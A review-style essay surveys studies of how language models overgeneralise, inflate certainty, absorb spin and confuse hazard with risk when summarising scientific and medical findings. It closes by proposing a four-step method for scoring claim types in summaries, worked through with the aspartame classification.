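Whether a generic misleads depends on how people read it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine to 432 people, 192 with at most an undergraduate degree and 240 with a higher one. The researchers wrote three versions of each conclusion, one as a generic, one in the past tense and one with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests", and each participant saw one version. Participants rated on five-point scales how widely the conclusion applied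 and how credible it was. The researchers also put the questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

Overall, readers judged generics to apply more widely than the other versions, by about a third of a point. Compared with the generics, they found the past-tense versions very slightly more credible and the hedged versions less credible. Psychologists rated the generics about 0.3 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers about 0.5 points narrower. ChatGPT-5, however, rated them 0.25 points broader than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points broader. Both models also rated them much more credible.

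The researchers then asked for the best way to report a statistically significant result of medium size. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its answers, while 6% of the people who made a choice did so. Most people preferred "the study suggests", as did DeepSeek.

These ratings suggest that a scientist may write a generic expecting readers to infer its limits, and that lay readers and models do not infer them to the same extent. The ratings do not show why models write generics. A high rating could also be correct, since DeepSeek often cited other research on the same subject to justify its answers.

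Laypeople in the study also treated past-tense conclusions as applying nearly as widely as generics. A model that changes "was associated" to "is associated" may therefore do them little extra harm, but keeping the past tense may not protect them much either.

One of the conclusions was that patients with endometriosis are at greater risk of infertility. Peters and colleagues asked readers how widely this applied and how credible it was, but not how large they thought the extra risk was. The answers therefore can't show whether readers turn a general statement about harm into an estimate of their own chances.

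### Certainty, one sentence at a time

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied certainty instead of scope. They asked models to rewrite a text and checked whether the new version expressed the same confidence as the old one. If c(x) is the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change is:

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain, and a negative δ means it sounds less certain. Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites with a nonzero δ. It counts changes in both directions, so a model that hedged everything would also score badly.

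Nobody can measure c(x) directly from a text, so a model judge rated which of the two texts sounded more confident and whether the difference was clear or slight. Its ratings matched the average human opinion better than a typical person's did.

Belem and colleagues used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them selected for uncertain wording. Using single sentences made the models less likely to add unrelated material or drop a claim. Five models paraphrased each sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings as a *New York Times* journalist would, and simplified the X-ray sentences. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that distorted certainty.

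| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of the models raised certainty about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On the scientific sentences, however, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often, and on the X-ray sentences Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

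In a typical case, a study concluded that a specialty's culture and the influence of peers "appears to be" important in decisions about antibiotics, and Claude Haiku wrote that the decision "is heavily influenced" by them. Much milder changes also counted, such as when a paper's "we show" became "our findings demonstrate".

The rates fall sharply if only clear differences count. For news rewriting, they drop from 44.3–75.3% to 4.3–15.6%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The direction of the error is therefore better established than its size, and most of the changes in the table are small.

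Belem and colleagues suggest that the X-ray sentences fared better because they describe a particular patient. A model's training data may contain many confident statements about a general scientific claim but none about this patient's lungs. The prompts could also have contributed. Models were instructed to avoid copying phrases when paraphrasing scientific findings, but not when paraphrasing X-ray sentences, and avoiding copying makes it harder to keep a "may". The prompt for simplifying included an instruction to preserve all clinical information. But the prompts can't be the whole explanation, because in a later test on longer texts, only the X-ray prompt discouraged copying, and the X-ray reports still had the lower rates.

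Belem and colleagues tested another possible cause, that models strengthen the claims they agree with and weaken the rest. They asked the models how far they agreed with each scientific claim and found no meaningful correlation. They also mention training on human preferences, which may favour decisive answers, as a possible cause, but did not test it.

Human journalists strengthen claims too. Belem and colleagues ran the same judge on journalists' sentences about the same scientific findings and found distortion in 23.9% of them, well below every model's rate for news. They warn that this isn't a controlled comparison. The journalists were writing whole articles for their own readers, and may have known more about the research than one sentence could convey. The sample may also understate how often journalists distort findings, because it included only news sentences that people had already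 rated as a close match for the finding.

### Repetition, size and length

A scientific claim may pass through a press release, a news story and a chatbot before it reaches a reader. Belem and colleagues imitated such a chain by having each model paraphrase its own output five times. Most of the change in the scientific findings came in the first round, but changes to the X-ray sentences kept accumulating, nearly always towards more certainty. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of about 20% of these sentences after one round and 40% after five.

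In one sentence about an X-ray, the description of tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) changed from "could be" to "may be present" and finally to "are present". The first change looks harmless, and an editor who compared each version only with the previous one might approve them all.

Using larger models did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 distorted 55.7% of the news rewrites, compared with 74.8% for Claude Haiku. Gemini 3.5 Flash distorted 69.5%, slightly fewer than the lighter Gemini model, while GPT-5.4 distorted 46.1%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 nano. On paraphrased X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 mini, a mid-sized model, did best, distorting 11.1%.

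Shortening a text explains some of the inflated certainty, because hedges are easy to cut. But several models raised certainty in roughly half of their news rewrites even when the new sentence was within one word of the original length, which they could do by using a stronger verb.

The experiment closest to ordinary summarising used 500 whole abstracts, which the models either paraphrased or summarised in one sentence. The judge first matched each claim in the abstract with its counterpart in the new text. Certainty changed in 15.0% to 24.8% of the matched claims. This rate was lower than for single sentences, but the changes were more lopsided, with increases 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Belem and colleagues treat these results as initial evidence because they have not checked the matching procedure against human judgements. The procedure compares only matched claims, so it would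 not count a warning about dose that a summary left out.

### Opposite results for the same remedies

The two studies seem to give contradictory advice about lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each piece of text. At temperature 0 the model always takes the likeliest piece, which is called greedy decoding. Peters and Chin-Yee found that this cut the odds of a generalised summary by 76%. If half of a model's summaries were generalised at the usual setting, about 19% would be at temperature 0. Belem and colleagues, however, found that greedy decoding raised distortion by 9% to 20%.

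Instructions to be accurate also had opposite effects.

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise an abstract or article | Mostly rewrite a single sentence |
| What counts as an error | A generic, a present-tense result or advice that the source lacks | Any change in how confident the text sounds |
| Who judges | People | A language model |
| Effect of temperature 0 | Fewer generalised summaries | More distorted rewrites |
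| Effect of instructions | Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of generalising | Asking models to preserve meaning and certainty reduced distortion |

These results can all be correct, because the studies measured different things. "The drug may reduce pain" is in the present tense and counts as a generalisation, but it expresses little certainty. "The drug definitely reduced pain in these patients" expresses high certainty without generalising. A setting could easily make a model keep the past tense but drop the hedges.

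The tasks may also explain why the results for temperature differ. A model that summarises an abstract can reuse its sentences, and always taking the likeliest wording may encourage this. Belem and colleagues tested greedy decoding only on tasks that pushed the model away from the source's wording. In one, the model had to avoid copying, and in the other it had to write newspaper prose, where the likeliest wording may well be more confident. No one has tested this explanation, but researchers could do so by scoring one set of summaries, at both temperatures, for both scope and certainty.

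Peters and Chin-Yee compare the failure of their accuracy prompt to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. Another possible explanation is summary length. They scored a summary as generalised if it contained even one generalised statement, so a longer summary had more chances to be counted. If the models wrote more when asked for accuracy, the number of generalised summaries would have risen even if each sentence was as careful as before. The regression did not control for length. The effect also varied by model, with generalised summaries rising from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek and falling from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

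Belem and colleagues added three instructions one at a time: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate (make things up), and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases of scientific findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The first two instructions reduced increases and decreases in certainty about equally, and only the third made the two nearly equal.

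About 40% of the rewrites still differed from their source in certainty. These errors cancelled out on average, but an individual patient's report could still be wrong. Some of the differences are presumably slight or reflect noise in the judge's verdicts, but an instruction to preserve certainty is clearly not enough on its own.

### Fewer hedges in machine-learning papers

Hedges may also be disappearing from the source texts if researchers use these models to edit their own work. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) compared papers from four machine-learning conferences before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The frequency of words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" in the abstracts fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The frequency of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" hardly changed.

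Jang and colleagues argue that if researchers had simply become bolder, they would also have used more assertive words. They think the pattern fits models removing cautious wording. It might, but researchers can also cut a "may" without adding a "prove", and the comparison does not show which abstracts a model had edited. It also uses a single dividing date and does not adjust for changes in the topics or length of papers.

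Hedges were also declining before ChatGPT existed. Thelwall cites a study by Yao and colleagues, who counted hedges in 2,652 articles in the journal *Science* and found that hedging became less frequent between 1997 and 2021.

A rough calculation also suggests that editing by language models is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share applied throughout the later period, those abstracts would have had to lose all their hedges to produce a 22.8% fall. Machine-learning researchers may use the models more than other computer scientists do, and their use may have grown since, so editing could still explain much of the fall.

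### Where hazard and risk slip through

A rewrite can keep the scope and certainty of its source and still change the type of claim. The table shows both measures for four examples. The first two simplify summaries from Peters and Chin-Yee's study, and the other two are invented. The certainty verdicts are guesses at what a judge would decide.

| Source text | Rewrite | Counts as a new generalisation? | Change in certainty? | What happened to the claim |
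|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery was associated with less cancer. | Surgery is associated with less cancer. | Yes | Probably not | It is still an association. |
| Each healthy factor was associated with a lower risk of diabetes. | Each healthy choice lowers the risk of diabetes. | Yes | Probably | An association became a cause. |
| Aspartame is possibly carcinogenic to humans. | People who consume aspartame are possibly at risk of cancer. | No | Probably not | An evidence grade for a hazard became a statement about risk. |
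| At current intakes, the pesticide poses little risk. | The pesticide poses little risk. | No | Probably not | The exposure disappeared. |

In the aspartame example, the sentence keeps the word "possibly" but uses it to describe people's chances of cancer instead of the strength of the evidence. A model could write that sentence even while strictly following an instruction to preserve the degree of certainty.

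The remedies for overgeneralising don't prevent the confusion of hazard with risk either. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers could make their systems summarise results in the past tense. That suits a clinical trial, which was carried out once on particular patients. But a hazard classification is a general statement about a substance, so the present tense is correct, and "aspartame was possibly carcinogenic" would suggest that IARC had since changed its classification.

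A measure of certainty would catch some of the cruder cases. One X-ray report described a cloudy area in a lung as "concerning for pneumonia", and a model simplified this to "indicating a strong likelihood of pneumonia". The judge used by Belem and colleagues scored this as a clear increase in certainty. It would probably do the same if "can cause cancer" became "will probably cause cancer". There are far fewer signs of increased certainty when "can cause cancer" becomes "poses a cancer risk", and a human editor is also more likely to miss this change.

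## Whether models convey how good the evidence is

To convey how good the evidence is, a model has to identify weak evidence when asked, account for the weakness when not asked, and report it in the summary. A model that does one of these may not do the others.

### Spin in cancer trials

Spin is wording that makes a trial's results look more favourable than the data warrant. In *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), Yun, Zhang and colleagues tested 22 models on spin, using abstracts from an earlier experiment by Boutron and colleagues on clinicians and cancer researchers. Boutron's team had collected 30 abstracts of cancer trials that presented the treatment favourably even though the trial found no statistically significant difference in the main outcome. They rewrote each abstract without the spin, kept it within 25 words of the original length, and replaced the drugs' names with labels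 such as "treatment A".

In one pair, a breast cancer drug had not significantly delayed disease progression. The spun version concluded that the drug was "at least as effective" as the comparator and that the results slightly favoured it. The rewritten version concluded that the drug was "not more effective".

When asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97% and GPT-4o mini 85%, while some models gave the same answer for every abstract.

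Separately, the researchers asked the models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely treatment A was to benefit patients. Both versions describe the same trial, so the ratings should be about the same. The human experts had rated the treatment 0.71 points higher after reading the spun version. The models rated it 3.38 points higher on average, and every model had a larger gap than the experts. Even the models that were good at detecting spin accepted much of it when asked about the treatment's benefit.

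The two versions differed in content. For example, the rewritten breast cancer abstract also gave the death rates, so part of the gap may be a reasonable response to extra information. But the experts read the same pairs, so this doesn't explain why the models' gap was almost five times as large as the experts'.

Yun and colleagues then had every model summarise the abstracts in language suitable for a fifth-grader. Three of the models rated the treatment again, using only these summaries. They scored it 2.47, 3.59 and 4.32 points higher when the summary came from a spun abstract, about the same gaps as for the abstracts themselves. The summaries apparently kept the spin, though there is no sign that the models added to it.

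No people rated the summaries, which is a serious weakness because the model judges are also susceptible to spin. The size of the gap depended mostly on which model rated the summary, not on which one wrote it. The spun breast cancer abstract still gave the confidence interval and p-value for the main outcome, so a careful summariser could have reported that the trial found no significant difference, even if a faithful summary of a spun abstract should arguably contain the spin.

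Prompting reduced the effect of spin on the ratings. When the researchers told the models which abstracts contained spin, the average gap between ratings of the spun and rewritten versions fell from 3.38 to 1.94 points. When they gave each model its own earlier verdict, the gap fell to 2.59. Asking the model to look for spin and then rate the treatment in the same prompt worked best, cutting the gap to 1.14. GPT-4o mini's rating of one spun abstract about cervical screening dropped from 7 to 4, while its rating of the rewritten version dropped from 3 to 2. The researchers tested this prompt only on ratings, so it has not been shown to improve summaries.

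The results were weaker on a second set of 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. The models detected spin 60% of the time, and the rating gap was 1.99 points. Giving models their own verdicts did not help. GPT-4o had rewritten these abstracts and may have left some of the spin in, which would have made the two versions more alike. All the models in the study are at least two generations old.

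### Working from the abstract alone

Yun and colleagues cite a study that found spin in about 60% of abstracts of trials whose main result was not significant. Models that cannot get past a paywall may have only the abstract to work from.

Thelwall found earlier that abstracts often make stronger claims than discussions. This suggests that abstracts could make models overconfident, but he did not test that directly. His model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, had the full text of all the roughly 14,000 articles it rated.

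The model never had to work from an abstract alone. If it had, it might have discounted the confident wording, as an experienced reader does, although the experiment with spin gives little reason to expect that. Providing the full text would not fully solve the problem, since the conclusions sometimes made even stronger claims than the abstracts. A direct test would give one copy of a model the abstract and another the full paper, then compare how strongly the two summaries state the result.

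### Grading evidence from memory

People often ask a chatbot about a treatment without giving it a source, so the model has to judge the evidence from what it learned in training. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested this with questions from more than 8,500 reviews of evidence on health treatments by Cochrane, a non-profit network. The models had to choose one of the four GRADE levels or "missing". GPT-5 chose correctly 38.8% of the time and GPT-4o mini 32.1%. GPT-4o had extracted the reference labels from the abstracts, so some of those labels may be wrong.

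The model's ratings of evidence quality for heart guidelines were roughly in the right order but too close together. On a scale from 1 to 5, recommendations backed by several randomised trials averaged just over 4, while those based on limited data or expert opinion averaged 3.6 to 3.8, which few readers would take to mean weak evidence.

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) reports even worse results for 22 downloadable models. On a four-level scale, the typical model correctly graded the evidence behind single-sentence claims 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations, the numbers they compute internally while processing a claim, was right 47% of the time. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry information about the strength of evidence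 but do not express it.

That conclusion needs qualifying. Since 48.5% of the test claims were graded "low", a program that always answered "low" would have scored higher than the typical classifier. The classifiers ranked the claims better than chance, but a classifier that used only the claims' wording, without any language model, ranked them better still. The activations may therefore contain mostly information about vocabulary.

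The grades are unusual because about 96% of the graded claims came from single trials and were graded by how the trial's risk of bias ranked against that of the other trials in the collection. A human expert could hardly work out such a ranking from one sentence. The low scores are weak evidence of whether a model would correctly report a grade it has been given.

### Grading evidence from the studies

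In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews. Each of the 284 questions had five possible answers: the treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, its effect was uncertain, or there was too little data. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers' conclusions 62% of the time.

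Models agreed with the reviewers more often when the reviewers had rated the evidence more certain, and least often when the right answer was "uncertain effect". The pattern persisted when the prompt told the models to describe each study's design and grade its evidence before answering. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism towards weak findings.

They are probably right, but the questions may explain some of the pattern. Reviewers are more likely to call an effect uncertain when the evidence is poor, and "uncertain" is a harder judgement to reproduce than "higher" or "lower". The same researchers also found that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the individual studies agreed with the review and 41% when none did, but this result is partly circular because DeepSeek V3 itself classified which studies agreed.

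Models also differ from reviewers on risk of bias, one of the factors that determine a GRADE level. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, their overall judgements matched Cochrane's 57.5% of the time for the effect of being assigned to a treatment and 70% for the effect of adhering to it. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found agreement clearly better than chance but below that of the best pairs of human reviewers, who agree roughly 80% of the time, though some pairs agree much less.

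### Correct labels without a paper trail

In *CalBrief*, Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) tested whether models could label the strength of evidence and give reasons for the label. They assembled 16 packages of related papers about AI, not health, and 96 takeaways from them. People checked every takeaway and labelled it "moderate" if benchmark results or several consistent sources directly supported it, and "weak" if the support was partial, indirect or narrow. Two annotators independently labelled 12 of the takeaways and agreed on all of them.

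Under the labelling guide, limited scope alone did not make a takeaway weak. For example, "The method improves scores on this benchmark" could be moderate even if nobody had tried the method elsewhere.

When asked directly, three models chose the right label for 64% to 69% of the takeaways. Always answering "moderate" would have scored 64%, so the models did little better, though two of them identified a fair number of the weak takeaways. The direct answers did not include an organised record of what each paper contributed or what evidence was missing.

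The researchers also built a pipeline that does keep such a record. It identifies each paper's role, lists the gaps in the evidence, and then applies fixed rules to assign a label. It got only 3 of the 96 labels right and downgraded 59 of the 61 moderate takeaways.

Fu and colleagues traced about 63% of the shortfall to the choice of labels. The pipeline could also answer "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence", which were always scored as wrong because the reference labels included only "moderate" and "weak". GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash lost much of their accuracy when offered the same two extra options without the pipeline. This loss is partly an artefact of the scoring, since "uncertain" is a reasonable description of a weak takeaway. When the researchers counted both extra labels as "weak", Claude Sonnet did better than it had with only two labels, but the other two models did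 not.

Another 36% came from the pipeline's rules, which penalised a takeaway for lacking evidence it didn't need. They would downgrade a claim about a benchmark, for example, because nobody had tested the method in the real world. Gaps in the record therefore led to labels that the record didn't justify. The record was also unreliable, since the pipeline identified the papers' roles correctly only 46% of the time. Requiring the directly prompted models to fill in the same record did not solve the problem, because they then labelled nearly everything "moderate".

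A summariser could make the same mistake with hazards. For example, it could describe the evidence that processed meat can cause cancer as weak only because IARC has not estimated how likely a particular person is to get cancer from eating it.

### Whether the certainty of Cochrane reviews survives

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) is the most direct test of GRADE levels in machine-written answers. It uses 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four downloadable models answered each question three times as agents that could search medical databases, and they usually found the review. A model judge scored the answers.

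The GRADE level was missing or more than one step from the reviewers' in only 2% to 4% of the attempts, but 19% to 33% did not use the wording that the level requires. This problem was worst where a hedge was needed. In a typical answer, the model rated the evidence as low certainty but wrote that the treatment "makes little or no difference", where GRADE calls for "may make".

| Certainty in the review | Attempts without matching wording |
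|---|---|
| High | 10% |
| Moderate | 29% |
| Low | 48% |
| Very low | 5% |

Very low certainty may have been easy because the expected phrase, "very uncertain", is the whole message and not a small word inside it.

Agents that had read the review still described the effect too strongly in 114 of 639 answers (18%). These agents usually reported the reviewers' grade but did not apply it to the sentence that most people will remember.

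Gumus acknowledges limits to this finding. Physicians have not finished reviewing the scoring rules, and they may decide that a plain "little or no difference" is acceptable. That phrasing accounts for nearly half of the answers whose wording was judged too strong. A second model judge found almost the same failure rate, but no human has graded the answers. The test also did not include any of the leading commercial models.

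When Gumus hid the review and limited the agents to earlier research, failed answers more often understated the certainty of the evidence. An AI assistant examined 17 of these answers and found that 10 gave a lower level of certainty than the reviewers had and 2 overclaimed. The agents could not see everything the reviewers had seen, so their caution may have been justified.

Two studies of plain-language summaries are more encouraging. In *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries*, Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan (2025) had ChatGPT-4 rewrite 275 Cochrane abstracts about cancer treatments in three ways, one of them deliberately emotional. They classified the abstracts and rewrites as conclusive, inconclusive or unclear, based largely on the quality of the evidence, and found that every rewrite fell into the same category as its original abstract.

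Those categories are broad enough that a summary could drop "probably" without changing category, since high and moderate certainty both count as conclusive. It could also state a low-certainty benefit as a fact and still count as inconclusive by adding that more research is needed. A measure of how confident and authoritative the words sound suggests such a shift in tone. The reviewers' own plain-language summaries had a median of 50, while ChatGPT's had medians of 67 to 80.

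However, the reviewers' summaries are not a high standard. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) compared 18 published summaries with 18 that ChatGPT-4o wrote from the same reviews' abstracts. Two members of a Cochrane editorial group, who did not know who had written each summary, judged that the limitations of the evidence were described adequately in 64% of assessments of ChatGPT's summaries and 36% of assessments of the human-written ones.

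Both assessors were co-authors of the study. The researchers had also refined a long prompt based on Cochrane's guidance until it worked well, so an ordinary user who types "summarise this" shouldn't expect the same result. Still, the comparison suggests that a model with good instructions can report limitations more reliably than many researchers do, even if about a third of its summaries fall short.

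### Strong evidence for a small effect

In all these tests, the usual danger is that a summary will make weak evidence sound strong. When the evidence is strong but the effect is small, the summary may instead report the evidence grade as if it were the size of the effect.

A Cochrane review of cholera vaccines, whose results Polzak and colleagues reprint, shows how far the two can diverge. These are its figures for two doses of the vaccine Shanchol.

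| Follow-up | Reduction in cholera cases | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 37% | High |
| Two years | 64% | Moderate |
| Five years | 80% | High |

A summary might correctly report "strong evidence of protection after one year and moderate evidence after two", but a reader could easily conclude that protection fades in the second year, even though the estimate is higher then. If the next rewrite shortened this to "strong protection after one year and moderate protection after two", it would present the strength of the evidence as the size of the effect.

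A missing effect size is harder to catch than a missing hedge. If the evidence is weak, an editor can check that the summary has kept words such as "may" or "very uncertain". But GRADE calls for a plain verb when the evidence is strong, as in "the vaccine reduces cases of cholera", and that sentence is correct whether the reduction is 5% or 95%. Readers need the number or a word like "slightly" to know how large the effect is.

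Words such as "strong" and "high" can also describe either evidence or effects. Wang and Chen cite the addition of chemotherapy to radiotherapy for cervical cancer, where high-quality evidence shows a 6% improvement in five-year survival. "Strong evidence that it improves survival" and "evidence that it strongly improves survival" differ by little more than the position of one word. Both express confidence, so a check for changes in certainty could easily miss the difference.

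In the extreme case, strong evidence shows that there is no effect. One question in Gumus's benchmark comes from a review that found, with high certainty, that a treatment made no difference. "High-certainty evidence on the treatment" would accurately describe that review, but someone who read only those words might well want the treatment.

Gumus labels 15 of the 65 questions as cases where the reviewers' wording doesn't match the estimate, such as a statistically clear reduction that the reviewers considered too small to matter to patients. For these questions, Gumus accepts several ways of stating the conclusion. Gumus scores the effect estimate and the certainty separately, so an answer needs both for full marks.

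The agents were asked for the estimate with its confidence interval, and practically every answer by an agent that had read the review included it. People who ask for a summary don't usually request these figures, and a one-sentence summary has little room for them. But for the cholera vaccine, one sentence can give both the certainty of the evidence and the size of the effect: "High-certainty evidence shows that two doses prevent just over a third of cases in the first year."

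## How to score whether a summary keeps the type of claim

No published instrument appears to score whether a summary has turned a claim about hazard into a claim about risk, but researchers have built most of the parts. Existing methods can extract claims from a text, match them with the claims in a source, and estimate whether the causal wording or the certainty has changed. A person or model judge scoring the summary would also have to label each claim's type and decide what to compare the summary with.

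### Why ordinary checks miss the change

The oldest automatic scores, such as ROUGE, count the words or short phrases a summary shares with a reference text. Suppose the reference is the invented sentence "Aspartame is a possible cancer hazard for humans". A summary that replaces "hazard" with "risk" keeps seven of the eight words and scores very well. "Scientists have limited evidence that the sweetener can cause tumours" is much closer in meaning, but it scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

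*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) compares human judgements of factual errors with word-overlap scores and with two kinds of metric designed to find such errors. An entailment metric estimates whether the source text implies what the summary states. A question-answering metric generates questions about the summary and checks whether the source and the summary give the same answers.

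*PlainQAFact* (2025) applies the question-answering method to plain-language medical summaries. In one version, a language model first lists the most important keywords in the summary. For "Aspartame is a possible cancer risk for humans", these would probably be "aspartame", "cancer" and "humans". A question about "cancer" might be "What could aspartame cause?", and the source would give the same answer. The summary would pass because no question asks how likely the cancer is.

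An entailment metric could also miss the confusion, because it learns from ordinary English, in which "hazard" and "risk" are near-synonyms, and so may treat one as implying the other. Asking a model judge for an overall score may not help either. *PlainQAFact* includes a prompt that tells Llama 3.1 to rate a summary's factuality from 0 to 100 against the abstract but doesn't mention types of claim.

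These metrics' scores can also change when an edit keeps the meaning. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite summaries without changing their facts, and some metrics' scores changed more after these rewrites than after real errors were corrected. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) found that every metric it tested was sensitive to some edits that preserved the meaning. For example, AlignScore scores dropped sharply when legal summaries were paraphrased. This is a serious weakness for judging plain-language summaries, which have to rephrase their sources. Such a metric could penalise a good explanation of a hazard and pass a near-copy with one crucial word changed.

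### Four steps

Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, argues that fact-checking software, which sorts claims into true and false, misses the subtle changes that are common in science journalism. Wright proposes to find passages that discuss the same information and then measure how it changed. For claim types, this can be done in four steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** Split the source and the summary into single claims, and keep the sentence that each one came from.
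2. **Align them.** Match each claim in the summary with the claim in the source that it represents.
3. **Label them.** Record the type, exposure, magnitude and certainty of every claim.
4. **Compare the labels.** Note whether the summary kept, changed, dropped or added each of them.

*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) uses a similar procedure for summaries of American civil rights cases. A model extracts 26 kinds of information, such as the filing date and the parties, from a machine-written summary and from an expert's summary. It stores each item with its supporting text, then compares the two sets of items. For an item with a single value, a match earns 1 point, a mismatch 0, and an item that is correct but less complete or more detailed than the expert's earns half a point.

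Their results show why a scorer has to start from the source's claims as well as the summary's. For 10 of the 12 models, precision (the share of the extracted items that were right) was at least 10 points higher than recall (the share of the expert's items that the summary included). The models omitted information more often than they invented it. A scorer who only checked whether each statement in a summary was true would miss omissions, such as a missing dose.

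It is better to record a missing dose as a separate error than to give the summary half a point, which would hide the omission in the average score.

Aligning summary sentences with a paper's findings is hard because similar sentences can report different findings. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (Wright, Pei and colleagues, 2022) presents SPICED, a collection of 6,000 pairs, each containing a finding from a paper and a sentence from a news story or tweet. People with relevant degrees rated 3,600 of the pairs from 1 (completely different information) to 5 (completely the same). Software labelled the rest, which were clear matches or mismatches.

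Standard similarity software gave a score of 0.88 out of 1 to a pair of sentences about the sweetener erythritol and body fat. People rated the same pair 1 out of 5, because the paper's sentence was about how consistent the results were and the news sentence reported a specific difference between groups. The software gave a pair about adult offenders only 0.38, but people rated it 4.4.

Even a correct alignment does not show that the summary kept the claim unchanged. Wright and colleagues give the example of a paper that associated dietary magnesium with lower mortality, and a tweet about it that read "#Magnesium saves lives". The two clearly concern the same finding, but the tweet presents the association as causal.

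The labels in the third step are answers to four questions. The example in the table is the sentence about the invented pesticide veltrazine: "Of 1,000 farm workers who spray veltrazine for 20 years, about 4 will develop kidney cancer because of it."

| Label | Question | Answer for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Is this a hazard, a risk, an association, a cause or an evidence grade? | Risk |
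| Exposure | Who is exposed, to how much, and for how long? | Farm workers who spray for 20 years |
| Magnitude | How large is the risk or the effect? | About 4 in 1,000 |
| Certainty | How confident does the text sound? | It has no hedge beyond "about" |

Magnitude can be left blank when scoring a hazard claim, because such claims usually don't state one. If the summary gives a magnitude that the paper's claim doesn't, it has changed the claim, even if the number is correct.

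### An illustration with aspartame

The expert bodies IARC and JECFA announced their conclusions about aspartame in a joint press release, *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (July 2023). JECFA is the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives, which WHO runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The release is a suitable worked example because it contains both a hazard classification and a risk assessment and explains how they differ.

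IARC based its Group 2B classification on limited evidence that aspartame causes a type of liver cancer. JECFA reaffirmed the acceptable daily intake of 40 mg per kilogram of body weight, or 2,800 mg a day for a 70 kg adult. If a can of diet drink contains 200 to 300 mg of aspartame, that adult would reach the limit at 9 to 14 cans a day, assuming they got none from other food.

A scorer could label the two main claims like this.

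| | IARC's claim | JECFA's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | There is limited evidence that aspartame can cause cancer in humans. | It is safe to consume up to 40 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. |
| Type | Evidence grade, for a hazard | Risk |
| Exposure | None given | Up to 40 mg per kilogram a day |
| Magnitude | None given | "Safe", with no probability |
| Certainty | Limited evidence | No hedge |

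JECFA's claim is hard to label because the release describes risk assessment as determining the probability of harm but gives only a limit, not a probability. "Risk" is still the best label, since the claim concerns what happens at a stated exposure. IARC's claim is also hard to label, as one scorer might call it a hazard and another an evidence grade. The instructions need a rule for these cases, such as labelling the claim as an evidence grade and noting what it grades.

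Here are three invented summaries of the release:

- **Faithful:** "IARC found limited evidence that aspartame can cause cancer in humans, which does not tell us how likely it is to do so. JECFA considers up to 40 mg per kilogram of body weight a day safe."
- **Inflating the danger:** "Diet drinks may give you cancer, WHO warns. The danger starts at nine cans a day."
- **Denying the hazard:** "Aspartame does not cause cancer, WHO experts confirm. People can safely consume up to 40 mg per kilogram of body weight a day."

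The next table compares the type of each claim in the source with its type in the summaries.

| Type in the source | Faithful summary | Inflating summary | Denying summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence grade (IARC) | Evidence grade | Risk | Hazard, denied |
| Risk (JECFA) | Risk | Risk, but with the meaning reversed | Risk |

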